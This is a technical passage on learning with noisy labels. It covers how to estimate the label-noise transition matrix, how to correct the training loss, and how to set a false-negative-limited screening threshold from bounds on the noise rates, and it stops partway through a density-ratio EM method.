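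The estimator converges to the largest possible κ for any pair of distributions, but no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence that holds for every pair. Blanchard and colleagues obtain an error of order √(log n/n) by assuming that each class has cases that could not belong to the other. This assumption is stronger than irreducibility, and the running example does not satisfy it.

### Volume, clean subsets and confident learning

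Volume-based estimators do not search for anchor points. They fit a network for the true probabilities together with a candidate T, and penalize the logarithm of T's determinant. *DELTA* (2025), a method for training image generators on imperfect labels, uses such an estimator and cites a proof that it converges to the true T under suitable assumptions. With two classes the determinant is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, so the penalty favours the matrix with the most noise among those that fit, which is the same choice that maximal denoising makes.

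Another approach is to train a model on examples that seem to have correct labels and treat its predictions as the truth when estimating T. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) is one example. If the selected examples leave out faint positives, the model will probably classify other faint positives as healthy, and the estimate will count their correct positive labels as errors.

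Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, has a similar weakness. It works as follows:

1. Use cross-validation to get each case's predicted probabilities from a model that was not trained on it.
2. For each recorded class, average the predicted probability of that class over the cases recorded in it. This average is the class's cut-off.
3. Assign a case to a class if its predicted probability reaches that class's cut-off. If it reaches several cut-offs, choose the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, leave the case out.
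4. Count how many cases with each recorded label fall in each assigned class, and scale the counts to match the recorded totals.

The scaled table gives p, q and T, and the cases where the two labels differ are candidates for relabelling. The method is popular for cleaning data, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it is designed for overall accuracy and does not supply the estimates required for Neyman-Pearson classification.

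In the running example, 10% of people are ill and the records miss 30% of them at random, with no false positives, so p is 100% and q is 3.2%. Even if the model estimates the recorded probabilities perfectly, confident learning gives a p of about 80% and a q of 4.4%, because it classifies recorded positives who score below 0.82 as healthy. At a threshold of 0.355, these estimates imply an FNR of about −10%. A negative value at least shows clearly that the method has overestimated the noise.

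### Estimation by selective classification

*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single anchor point with a group of cases. It uses a selective classifier, which can decline to judge a case, only to select a group in which nearly all cases belong to a given class. The recorded labels in that group show how often the class receives each label. Averaging over many cases avoids relying on the model's probability for any one of them.

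The simpler of their two algorithms has four steps:

1. Split the recorded data into two halves.
2. For each class, train a classifier on the first half to distinguish cases with that recorded label from all others.
3. Rank the second half by the classifier's score. Among all groups of top-ranked cases above a minimum size, choose the one with the largest share of that recorded label.
4. Use the shares of the recorded labels in this group as the class's entries in T.

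The second algorithm trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for declining a case and chooses among them in the same way. It does not need to rank cases correctly within the accepted group, but it takes longer. On a data set with 26 classes and 20 penalty settings, it trained 520 classifiers.

**The error bound.** For a class j and a selection rule chosen on separate data, de Juan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated entry for that class is within

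C·(R + E) + √(2·log(K/δ)/N)

of the true value. Here K is the number of classes and N the number of accepted cases. R is the smallest share of cases from other classes that any rule could achieve while accepting the required minimum. It is close to zero if anchor points exist, and otherwise it leaves a bias that no amount of data removes. E measures how far the learned rule falls short of the best one, judged by recorded labels.

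The constant C is 2 divided by a margin. The margin is the probability that a true member of class j has the recorded label j, minus the highest probability that a member of any other class has that label. The method requires a positive margin, which means that each recorded label is more likely for members of its own class than for members of any other. With two classes, the margin equals 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, so in the example with error rates of 30% and 2%, C is 2/0.68, or 2.9. If 45% of each class is mislabelled as a single neighbouring class, the margin falls to 0.10 and C rises to 20.

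This appears to be the first finite-sample guarantee for estimating T, and it does not directly weaken as the number of features grows. Estimating a probability at a single point does become harder with more features. With ten features and a moderately smooth probability function, the best possible error shrinks as n to the power −1/12, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data.

However, the guarantee is too loose for a 5% limit. With two classes, δ = 5% and 10,000 accepted cases, the sampling term alone is 2.7 percentage points, which is more than ρ₋ in the example. The simpler algorithm's guarantee has a factor of 1,000 in place of the 2. With a half-sample of 10,000, it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, even if the rule accepts every case.

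**The choice of group size.** The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example, with a perfect score, if the method treats the top 1% of cases as ill, about 4% of them are healthy. The estimate of ρ₊ is then 33%, much closer to the true 30% than the anchor method's 47%.

Choosing the healthy group takes more care. De Juan and colleagues recommend plotting the share of the recorded label against the number of accepted cases and choosing the largest group on the level part of the curve. The curve typically fluctuates at first, levels off near the true value and then drops. In the example, the share of recorded negatives is 97.96% among the lowest-scoring 10% of cases and 97.58% among the lowest-scoring half. The curve would look flat between these two points, but using the larger group lowers the reported FNR at a threshold of 0.355 from 4.7% to 1.5%. A small group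 is safer, although estimating a ρ₋ of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 20,000 accepted cases.

**Experiments.** De Juan and colleagues added artificial class-conditional noise to four data sets and measured the mean absolute error of the estimated matrix. Under uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, and under flip noise, the wrong label for a given class is always the same. The third column below shows the error from assuming that all labels are correct, calculated from the noise settings.

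| Noise | Data and model | Assume no noise | Anchor method | Simpler algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 20% uniform | Letters, random forest | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 20% uniform | Satellite, logistic regression | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 45% flip | CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
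| 45% flip | Digits, neural network | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 45% flip | Letters, random forest | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 45% flip | Satellite, random forest | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

The results for the new algorithms are mixed. They do best where the anchor method fails badly, as on the letter data, where the anchor method does worse than assuming clean labels. When the noise rate varies at random between classes, at least one new algorithm beats the anchor method in every combination of data and model, though sometimes by very little. But under flip noise, the anchor method has the lowest error in two of the seven combinations, and under uniform noise, none of the three methods beats assuming clean labels for logistic regression on the satellite data.

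They also reduced the CIFAR-10 features to between 100 and 1,000 dimensions, with 5,000 training cases. The anchor method's error grew with the dimension, while the new algorithms' error stayed flat, as the theory predicts. These results are encouraging for estimating T in general. But for a screening limit, even the lowest error in the table, 0.005, is as large as the half-percentage-point error in ρ₋ that took the reported FNR from 5.0% to 0.8%. De Juan and colleagues also warn that the method may perform poorly on rare classes.

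### Correcting the loss

Once T is available, training can take it into account by correcting either the loss or the model's predictions. With error rates of 30% and 2%, T and its inverse are as follows, with the positive class first:

| | T | Inverse of T |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.44, −0.44 |
| Second row | 0.02, 0.98 | −0.03, 1.03 |

**Backward correction** multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be a case's losses under a positive and a negative label. The corrected loss is 1.44·ℓ₊ − 0.44·ℓ₋ if the recorded label is positive and −0.03·ℓ₊ + 1.03·ℓ₋ if it is negative.

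Suppose the model gives an ill patient a 20% probability of disease. The cross-entropy losses are ℓ₊ = 1.61 and ℓ₋ = 0.22, and the corrected losses are 2.22 for a positive record and 0.18 for a negative one. Since 70% of ill patients have a positive record, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × 2.22 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 1.61, which equals the loss under the true label. Patrini and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any loss and any invertible T.

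The average is right, but individual values vary more. The difference between the two corrected losses is (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), so for a true positive the random label adds a variance of

ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)·(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)²/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)².

In the example, inverting T multiplies the variance by 1/0.68², or 2.2. If both error rates were 40%, the factor would be 25, and at 45% it would be 100. The negative weights also let a flexible network keep reducing its training loss by memorizing the recorded positives, because for these labels the term −0.44·ℓ₋ falls without limit as the predicted probability of disease approaches 1. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which reduces the variance but leaves some of the bias.

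**Forward correction** applies T to the model's predictions and leaves the labels unchanged. If the model gives a patient a 20% probability of disease, the predicted probability of a positive record is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 15.6%. The loss is −log 0.156 = 1.86 if the recorded label is positive and −log 0.844 = 0.17 if it is negative. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities of a positive record match the actual ones, which happens when the model's output is the true probability of disease. This guarantee covers only the model that minimizes the average loss, but the method doesn't require inverting T, and the loss cannot become negative.

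With two classes and class-conditional noise, both corrections change the probability scale but not the ideal ranking. Correcting the scale would solve the problem of the clinic with the 2.97% cut-off if T is right. If the true error rates are 30% and 2%, a forward correction that uses 2.5% for ρ₋ instead of 2% would raise the clinic's FNR from 5.0% to 6.3%.

In experiments by Patrini and colleagues, the quality of the estimated T made a large difference. They gave 60% of the images of certain digits the label of a similar digit. Ordinary training reached 53% accuracy, while forward correction reached 97% with the true T and 65% with an estimated one. On CIFAR-100, again with 60% noise, ordinary training reached 17%, and forward correction reached 68% with the true T and 16% with the estimate. Estimation was easier with two classes. On film reviews in which 40% of one class had the wrong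 label, one of two networks reached 84.7% with the true T and 84.2% with the estimate, compared with 71.4% without correction.

Verified labels were more useful than correction on a real data set of a million clothing images. Ordinary training on the noisy labels gave an accuracy of 68.9%. Forward correction, with T calculated from 50,000 verified labels, raised it to 69.8%. Training on only the 50,000 verified images gave 75.2%. Training with forward correction and then fine-tuning on the verified images gave the best result, 80.4%.

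### Why correction can fail with the right matrix

Feng and colleagues found that even the exact matrix T does not help in long training, although researchers often blame the disappointing results of correction on bad estimates of T. Over 800 rounds on CIFAR images, forward correction initially did better than ordinary training but then lost its lead. They give three reasons for this.

**Memorization.** The guarantee for forward correction applies to the average over infinitely many labels, but a real training set usually has one label per case. A network that can memorize will minimize the loss on each case separately by assigning all probability to the true class most likely to produce the recorded label. With two classes and ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, this is always the recorded class, so the fully memorized solution is the same with and without correction.

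Memorizing wrong labels can do more harm when there are more classes. Feng and colleagues construct a matrix in which birds are labelled "dog" 45% of the time and dogs only 40% of the time, so a network that memorizes a "dog" label predicts "bird". In the same matrix, no recorded label leads to the prediction "cat". If the false-negative limit applied to cats, the FNR on the memorized cases would be 100%. De Juan and colleagues require a positive margin, which would rule out this matrix.

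**Training dynamics.** At each step, ordinary training pulls the prediction towards certainty in the recorded label. Forward correction pulls it towards the probability of each true class given the recorded label and the model's current prediction. For the patient with a 20% predicted probability of disease and a positive record, the target is 90% instead of 100%. But the target's odds are always 0.70/0.02 = 35 times the current odds, so repeated training on the same case still pushes the prediction towards certainty, only more slowly. The gradient also vanishes near certainty, which can leave the network stuck at a wrong label even where the corrected loss has its minimum elsewhere.

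Knowing the transition matrix T does not recover the information lost to label errors. A recorded label never carries more information about the true probabilities than a true label does, and with random errors it carries less. For example, if 20% of labels in each of two classes are wrong, a recorded label conveys at most 0.28 bits about the true label, compared with 1 bit for a correct one.

The first two explanations suggest limiting the network's ability to memorize. When Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, forward correction with the exact T improved accuracy, mostly at high noise, and made the probabilities consistently more reliable. They then combined forward correction with pretraining and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They trained only the linear classifier in one version (FEC) and the whole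 network in the other (JEC). The table below includes DivideMix, a leading selection method.

| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Forward correction | FEC | JEC | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 62.9% | 63.3% | 85.6% | 78.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 42.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
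| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0% | 87.2% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 10.1% | 10.2% | 44.1% | 16.2% | 31.5% |
| Clothing images, real noise | 69.0% | 69.8% | 61.9% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

Feng and colleagues describe the new versions as fully competitive with selection methods, a stronger claim than the results support. The better version beats DivideMix in only two of the nine CIFAR settings, both with 90% noise, and neither version beats it on the clothing images. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained with the same pretraining and Mixup but no correction, so it is unclear how much T contributed.

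In a last experiment, each image had between one and ten recorded labels. With more labels, correction with the exact T approached the accuracy of a method that was given information about which labels were correct, and its probabilities were much more reliable. In practice, repeated labels will help less if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, as the two mammogram readers did.

When a classifier has a false-negative limit, reliable probabilities matter more than a few points of accuracy. A network that has memorized its labels gives nearly every training case a score close to 0 or 1, and its overconfident scores may separate faint positives from healthy people poorly. A simple classifier on pretrained features mostly avoids these problems, with or without a corrected loss.

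## Setting the threshold from bounds on the noise

Estimates of p and q endanger the false-negative limit only if they overstate the noise. Yao and colleagues used this fact to design a version of the umbrella algorithm that takes p and q as inputs and raises the naive threshold as far as those values allow. If the noise is class-conditional and the inputs do not overstate it, the true FNR stays within the limit with high probability.

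### The correction

At any threshold, the recorded labels give two rates: the recorded FNR and the recorded specificity, which is the share of recorded negatives that the classifier calls negative. Under class-conditional noise, the recorded FNR exceeds the true one by (1 − p)(specificity − FNR), as shown earlier. The recorded specificity is also a mixture of the true rates, q·FNR + (1 − q)·specificity, and subtracting the recorded FNR from it gives

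recorded specificity − recorded FNR = (p − q)(specificity − FNR).

Solving this for the unknown difference, specificity − FNR, and substituting gives

true FNR = recorded FNR − [(1 − p)/(p − q)] × (recorded specificity − recorded FNR).

The part after the minus sign is the correction. The noise rates enter only through the multiplier M = (1 − p)/(p − q).

In the running example with p = 0.85 and q = 0.15, M is 0.15/0.70 = 0.214:

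| Threshold | Recorded FNR | Recorded specificity | Correction | True FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.52 | 5.0% | 25.7% | 4.4 points | 0.6% | 70% |
| 0 | 9.4% | 42.8% | 7.2 points | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.355 | 13.8% | 55.0% | 8.8 points | 5.0% | 36% |

The naive method sets the threshold at −0.52, where the recorded FNR reaches 5%. The best threshold has a recorded FNR of 13.8%, but most of the people counted as missed are healthy.

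### The algorithm

Yao and colleagues split the recorded positives at random into three equal parts and the recorded negatives into two. With positives scoring high, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the scoring function on one part of each group.
2. Score the second part of the recorded positives, which has n cases, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. These are the candidate thresholds.
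3. For the k-th lowest score, find uₖ, the level that the recorded FNR at this threshold exceeds with probability δ.
4. Use the remaining part of each group to estimate the correction at each candidate. Set negative corrections to zero.
5. Choose the largest k for which uₖ minus the correction is at most α.

When p = 1 and q = 0, the correction is zero and the method reduces to the original umbrella algorithm. The correction is never negative, so the new threshold is never lower than the naive one computed from the same candidates.

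Suppose the running example has 500 candidates, their scores fall where we would expect, and the correction is exact. At the 51st lowest score, uₖ is 12.5% and the correction is 7.5 points, which leaves just under 5%. The 52nd leaves 5.1%, so the algorithm picks the 51st. That puts the threshold near 0.07, where the classifier misses 2.7% of ill people and flags 47% of healthy ones. The naive method would use the 17th lowest score and flag about 79% of healthy people. With 500 correctly labelled positives, the figure would be 43%, so the correction removes most of the extra false positives caused by the noise.

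Anyone who wants to use the method will probably have to code it themselves, because the R package nproc, by Tong and colleagues, covers the original algorithm but has no function for noisy labels. The binary search that Yao and colleagues print for uₖ never updates its end points, so it is easier to compute uₖ exactly, as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

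### What the theorem guarantees

For the original umbrella algorithm, k is fixed before anyone looks at the scores, and the binomial formula gives the violation rate directly. Here k depends on the estimated correction, so it is random. The proof finds a fixed order that the chosen k exceeds only rarely, and applies the binomial formula to that order. To make this work, the theorem replaces α in step 5 with α − ε for some small positive ε. With exact p and q,

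P(true FNR > α) ≤ δ + δ₁ + δ₂ + 2·exp(−nc²ε²/(8M²C²)) + 2·exp(−n₊ε²/(8M²)) + 2·exp(−n₋ε²/(8M²)).

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of recorded positives and negatives used to estimate the correction, and δ₁ is the probability that training produces a score pointing the wrong way. C is an upper bound on the score densities of both recorded groups, c is a lower bound on the density for recorded positives, and δ₂ is the probability that the trained score violates these bounds.

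The proof still works for normally distributed scores, although their density falls towards zero in the tails and so goes below the floor. The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so we can rescale them until the recorded positives are uniform between 0 and 1. In the running example, c is then 1 and C is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

The sample sizes are a bigger problem. With M = 0.214 and an ε of one percentage point, each of the last two terms falls to 1% only when the corresponding part has about 19,500 cases. The term with C and c needs about 32 times as many. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with enough data, but it does not certify a threshold set with a few thousand cases.

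Yao and colleagues recommend ε = 0, having found almost identical results with ε = 0.0001, so their experiments make no allowance for sampling error in the correction. That error shrinks at the same rate as the umbrella algorithm's own margin, so collecting more data does not make it negligible. By a normal approximation, the violation rate in the running example is about 6% for a δ of 5%, which is tolerable, but it rises to about 13% with p = 0.7 and q = 0.3. The published experiments would not show the higher rate, because with exact inputs M was at most 0.214 in the plots (the running example's value) and at most 0.125 in the tables.

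### Results with exact inputs

Within that range, the algorithm keeps the violation rate below δ or only slightly above it. Yao and colleagues ran simulations with normally distributed features, repeating each setting 1,000 times. Violation rates were between 2.6% and 5.3% for a δ of 5%, and between 7.3% and 10.5% for a δ of 10%. With a 5% limit and 2,000 recorded cases per class, the average FPR fell from 49% to 35% when p was 0.95 and q was 0.05, and from 65% to 37% when p was 0.9 and q was 0.1.

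Small samples benefit much less. With 200 recorded cases per class and the milder noise, the FPR fell only from 71% to 69%. A third of 200 is about 67 cases, barely above the minimum of 59 needed to set a threshold.

Violation rates also stayed below a δ of 10% when the data came from other distributions. They ranged from 6.8% to 9.3% with features spread uniformly over two overlapping circles or drawn from a heavy-tailed t-distribution. On the spam data described earlier, where the limit protects genuine messages, they ranged from 8.0% to 9.6% across the four learning methods.

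Yao and colleagues also ran one test with a neural network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The limit applied to cars and trucks, and everything else, including ships and aeroplanes, formed the other class. To get p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, they gave 21% of the cars and trucks and 1% of the rest a wrong label. With 12,000 training images and α = δ = 10%, the violation rate was 9.9% and the FPR was 15%. The limit therefore held, but they did not run the naive method for comparison, so the test does not show how much the correction helped.

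### Why the inputs must understate the noise

Suppose someone supplies p# and q# instead of the true values. If p# is at least p and q# is at most q, the multiplier and the correction are too small, so the threshold is at or below the one that exact inputs would give, and the true FNR can only be lower. If the inputs overstate the noise, the algorithm subtracts too much and the threshold is too high.

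This table shows where the threshold settles in the running example with enough cases that sampling error no longer matters. The true values are 0.85 and 0.15, and the limit is 5%.

| p# and q# | True FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (naive) | 0.6% | 70% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.1% | 51% |
| 0.87 and 0.13 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 0.85 and 0.15 (exact) | 5.0% | 36% |
| 0.83 and 0.17 | 6.9% | 30% |
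| 0.80 and 0.20 | 10.6% | 23% |

An error of five points in the safe direction raises the FPR by 15 points, while the same error in the other direction more than doubles the FNR.

Yao and colleagues tested this in a simulation with true values of 0.95 and 0.05, a 10% limit and a δ of 10%. The violation rates were:

| Recorded cases per class | 0.93 and 0.07 (overstated) | 0.95 and 0.05 (exact) | 0.97 and 0.03 (understated) | Naive |
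|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21.8% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 32.4% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 46.2% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

When the noise is overstated, more data makes violations more frequent, because the error in M stays the same while the margin for sampling error shrinks. The violation rate would eventually approach 100%. The excess can still be small. In the simulated distributions, the true FNR in the overstated column settles at about 11.7%, 1.7 points over the 10% limit. A hospital might accept that excess, but it could not truthfully report that it was keeping the limit.

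The pattern was the same on the spam data. The violation rate was 22% to 24% with the overstated inputs, depending on the learning method, and 2% to 3% with the understated ones.

### Why a good estimate is not good enough

Estimating p and q from the noisy labels and plugging in the result can push the violation rate far above δ. Yao and colleagues tried this with a 2016 estimator by Liu and Tao, which takes the error rates from extreme predicted probabilities. With normally distributed features, true values of 0.95 and 0.05, and a δ of 5%, the violation rate again rose with more data, from 43% with 200 recorded cases per class to 95% with 2,000. On the overlapping circles it rose from 7% to 67%. The estimates evidently overstated the noise.

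To check whether a bad estimator was to blame, they also drew p# and q# from normal distributions centred on the true values, with a variance of one over the number of recorded cases per class. These inputs are unbiased and become more accurate as the sample grows, which is about as much as one can ask of an estimator. The violation rate was still between 19% and 21% at every sample size, for a δ of 10%.

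The reason is the same as for the missing ε. The inputs overstate the noise about half the time, and their error shrinks only as fast as the margin that would have to absorb it. (The normal approximation used above gives 22% for this simulation, so it seems roughly right.) With 2,000 recorded cases per class, the inputs were as accurate as an audit of about 95 cases from each recorded group, so using the point estimates from an audit of that size would roughly double the violation rate.

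Methods that correct the training loss do not solve this problem either. Yao and colleagues tested backward correction, and T-revision, which adjusts an estimated transition matrix during training. The setting was the simulation with a 10% limit and a δ of 10%, and the violation rates were:

| Recorded cases per class | T-revision | Backward correction, exact T | Backward correction, estimated T |
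|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71% | 99% | 98% |
| 500 | 68% | 98% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 77% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 13% | 13% |

This comparison is not entirely fair, because neither method takes α or δ as an input. The falling violation rates for backward correction are also misleading. The method aims for the lowest average error, and the classifier that achieves it in this simulation has an FNR of 13.2%, so a perfect correction would break the 10% limit every time. The violation rate of 13% with 2,000 cases means that training produced a different classifier, which labels more cases positive and has an FPR of about 20% instead of 13.2%.

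On the spam data, the baselines broke the limit in 75% to 83% of repetitions and let through 41% to 63% of spam. They were worse on both kinds of error than the adjusted umbrella algorithm, which let through 12% to 23%.

### Turning an audit into safe inputs

Yao and colleagues assume that domain experts supply the bounds. This is awkward for the experts, because the algorithm needs to know that *at least* a certain share of the recorded positives are wrong. A quality report is more likely to give an upper bound, such as *at most* 5% wrong, which the algorithm can't use.

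A relabelling audit can provide the right kind of bound. The user divides the tolerated violation rate between the audit and the threshold. For a total of 5%:

1. Relabel a random sample of recorded positives, and calculate a one-sided 99% upper confidence bound on p. Use it as p#.
2. Relabel a random sample of recorded negatives, and calculate a one-sided 99% lower confidence bound on q. Use it as q#.
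3. Run the algorithm with these inputs and δ = 3%.

The probability that at least one bound fails is at most 2%. If both hold, the threshold is no higher than the one computed from exact inputs, so it can break the limit only when that one would too. The threshold from exact inputs breaks the limit with a probability of about 3%, so the total probability of breaking it is at most about 5%. This argument holds even if the audited cases are also used to set the threshold.

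Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for this purpose. The relevant end of each one fails with probability 2.5%, so two of them use up the entire 5%.

The 3% is approximate because the correction has sampling error. Cautious inputs usually make up for this error. In the running example, with 400 relabelled cases per group, cautious inputs make the correction about 2.5 points too small, while its standard error with 500 cases in each part is about 0.4 points. Lowering δ from 5% to 3% also has little effect. It raises the minimum number of candidates from 59 to 69, and with 500 correctly labelled positives it moves the threshold only from the 17th lowest score to the 16th.

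The size of the audit matters much more. The next table assumes that the audit finds exactly 85% true positives among the recorded positives and 15% among the recorded negatives, and that candidates are plentiful.

| Relabelled per group | p# and q# | True FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 1 and 0 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.923 and 0.077 | 1.4% | 57% |
| 400 | 0.889 and 0.111 | 2.5% | 48% |
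| 2,000 | 0.868 and 0.132 | 3.7% | 42% |
| Everyone | 0.85 and 0.15 | 5.0% | 36% |

The first hundred cases relabelled in each group give the most benefit per case. Relabelling the recorded negatives is optional, since q# = 0 is always safe. With 400 recorded positives relabelled and the whole 2% allocated to p, the FPR would be about 50% instead of 48%. For a rare disease, q is close to zero, so leaving it out makes almost no difference. This option is useful because recorded negatives are the more expensive group to audit, though they still need auditing to check that the noise is class-conditional.

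### Are loose bounds worth having?

Zhang and colleagues object that people rarely know p and q, and that with loose bounds the algorithm may do no better than the naive method. In one of their simulations, with a 10% limit and 2,000 recorded cases per class, the FPR was 26.9% for the naive method, 27.6% for the algorithm with bounds on p and q, and 20.1% for the algorithm with their exact values.

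I put little weight on that comparison. The paper gives the bounds as max{p + δ/3, 1} and min{q − δ/3, 0}, and these formulas always return 1 and 0. If the code uses the same formulas, the algorithm ran with bounds that imply no noise. It would then have set aside a third of the recorded positives to estimate a correction of zero, which would explain why it did slightly worse than the naive method. The minimum and maximum have presumably been swapped, but it is unclear whether the error is only in the paper or also in the code.

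The objection still has something to it, as the spam results of Yao and colleagues show. Inputs of 0.97 and 0.03 are only two points from the truth, but they gave up much of the benefit:

| Learning method | Spam let through, naive | Inputs 0.97 and 0.03 | Exact inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | 27.2% | 25.4% | 20.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 31.4% | 31.4% | 22.6% |
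| Support vector machine | 21.8% | 19.9% | 18.3% |
| Random forest | 15.2% | 14.3% | 12.0% |

Linear discriminant analysis gained nothing, but these training sets had only 921 emails. In the simulation with 2,000 recorded cases per class, the same inputs lowered the FPR from 26.8% to 23.0%, compared with 20.1% for exact inputs. That is 57% of the possible gain, which matches the ratio of the two multipliers, 0.032 to 0.056.

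The usefulness of a bound therefore depends on how close it is relative to the amount of noise. A bound that is two points off loses 43% of the correction when 5% of recorded positives are wrong, but only 18% when 15% are wrong. Bounds help least when there is little noise, but the naive method is also least wasteful then. When there is a lot of noise, even a rough bound is worth having, as long as it errs in the right direction.

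### When the noise depends on the case

Everything so far requires class-conditional noise. Yao and colleagues leave noise that also depends on the features to future work. Under such noise, the current correction can do harm, because the healthy people among the recorded positives no longer score like healthy people in general.

The table covers three faults from earlier in the running example. It assumes that the disease is rare, so q is close to zero, and that the audit measured p exactly.

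| Fault in the recorded positives | True FNR, naive | True FNR, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the positives under 1 are missing | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| The same, and 3.7% are healthy people drawn at random | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 15% are healthy people who all score above 1 | 5.9% | 18% |

When the only fault is missing positives, p is 1 and there is nothing to correct. When healthy people are mixed in at random, the correction removes the only bias that was helping to keep the false-negative rate under the limit. The correction is worst with look-alikes, because the formula treats many of the recorded misses as look-alikes when almost none are, and so it subtracts real misses.

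With the look-alikes, the formula gives an impossible FNR of about −6% at the naive threshold. It is therefore worth plotting the corrected FNR across all thresholds before trusting any of them. If it is clearly negative over some range, the inputs overstate the noise or the noise is not class-conditional. The algorithm does not check for this, and the plot would not catch the second fault, because the corrected FNR looks normal in that case.

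The remaining check is the audit's test of whether wrong records depend on the score. The screening archive in the earlier worked example failed it badly, so no confidence bound on its p of 88% would make the corrected threshold safe, even though that value looks like a good input.

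## Fitting the classifier and the noise together

The adjusted umbrella algorithm needs p and q as inputs. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the recorded labels as they fit the classifier. Their method needs no prior knowledge of the transition matrix T, but its estimate of T can be wrong. Many noise rates fit the same records, so the method needs an assumption about how the true classes differ to choose between them.

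### The density ratio model

Let L again be a case's density among true positives divided by its density among true negatives. The density ratio model assumes that

log L = γ + β·g(x),

where g(x) is a list of features that the analyst chooses, and γ and β are unknown coefficients. Statisticians call this exponential tilting, because multiplying the healthy density by exp(γ + β·g(x)) gives the density of ill people. It amounts to assuming that a logistic regression on g(x) would be correct if the labels were. With more than two classes, each class has its own coefficients relative to one reference class.

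The model restricts only the ratio, so the scores of healthy people can have any distribution. In the running example, log L is 2x − 2, so g(x) = x is enough, with γ = −2 and β = 2. If the two normal distributions had different variances, log L would also contain an x² term, so g(x) would have to include x².

Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a positive record is ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·P(truly positive). In the model, P(truly positive) is a logistic curve from 0 to 1, so the chance of a positive record is the same curve squeezed between a floor of ρ₋ and a ceiling of 1 − ρ₊. With ρ₊ = 30% and ρ₋ = 2%, it runs from 2% to 70%. An ordinary logistic curve does not have this shape, so with enough data the floor and ceiling can be estimated from how the curve bends, even if few cases lie near either end.

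This removes the ambiguity described earlier, in which a share ε of ill people might look exactly like healthy ones. If they did, the ratio would change from L to (1 − ε)L + ε. In the running example, the log of this new ratio levels off at log ε for low scores, so it is no longer a straight line and a model with g(x) = x excludes it.

The density ratio model can also work where maximal denoising fails, as in the earlier example with correct labels and more variable scores among ill people. In that example, log L is a quadratic function of the score, so with g(x) = (x, x²) the model's estimate of p would approach 100% given enough data.

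Zhang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the recorded data determines all the unknowns under three conditions:

- No two classes have the same β.
- The features vary freely enough that the values of g(x) fill some open region.
- The table of true-class shares within each recorded class has an inverse with positive entries on the diagonal and no positive entries elsewhere.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. Taken literally, it excludes the paper's own simulation with unequal variances, where one feature is the sum of the squares of the others. The proof requires only that the exponential terms be linearly independent, and they are in that simulation.

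With two classes, the third condition means p > q. With more classes, plausible noise can violate it. Suppose the records list 20% of severe cases as moderate and 20% of moderate cases as healthy, but never list a severe case as healthy. The inverse then has a positive entry off the diagonal. But the proof uses this condition only to match the fitted groups to class names, which someone who knows the disease can usually do.

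### Empirical likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given model. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the model with the highest likelihood, which usually requires a formula for every distribution. Empirical likelihood replaces the formula with a list of weights, one for each observed case.

Healthy people are the reference class. The weight of a case is the probability that the healthy distribution assigns to it, so the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Multiplying each weight by exp(γ + β·g(x)) gives the distribution for ill people, so these products must also add up to one. The method looks for the weights, coefficients, class shares and T that together make the recorded data most probable.

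Each case has its own weight. With n cases and a share π of true positives, the best weight for a case is its estimated probability of being healthy, divided by n(1 − π). Substituting these weights into the log-likelihood gives, up to a constant, the sum of the log predicted probabilities of the recorded labels, where each prediction applies T to the output of a logistic regression. The method is therefore equivalent to forward correction with T fitted alongside the classifier instead of supplied in advance. A logistic regression with few coefficients also cannot memorize wrong labels the way the large networks in the earlier experiments did.

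### The EM algorithm

If the true labels were known, fitting the model would be easy. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between guessing them and refitting:

1. Start with a guess for the class shares, T and the coefficients.
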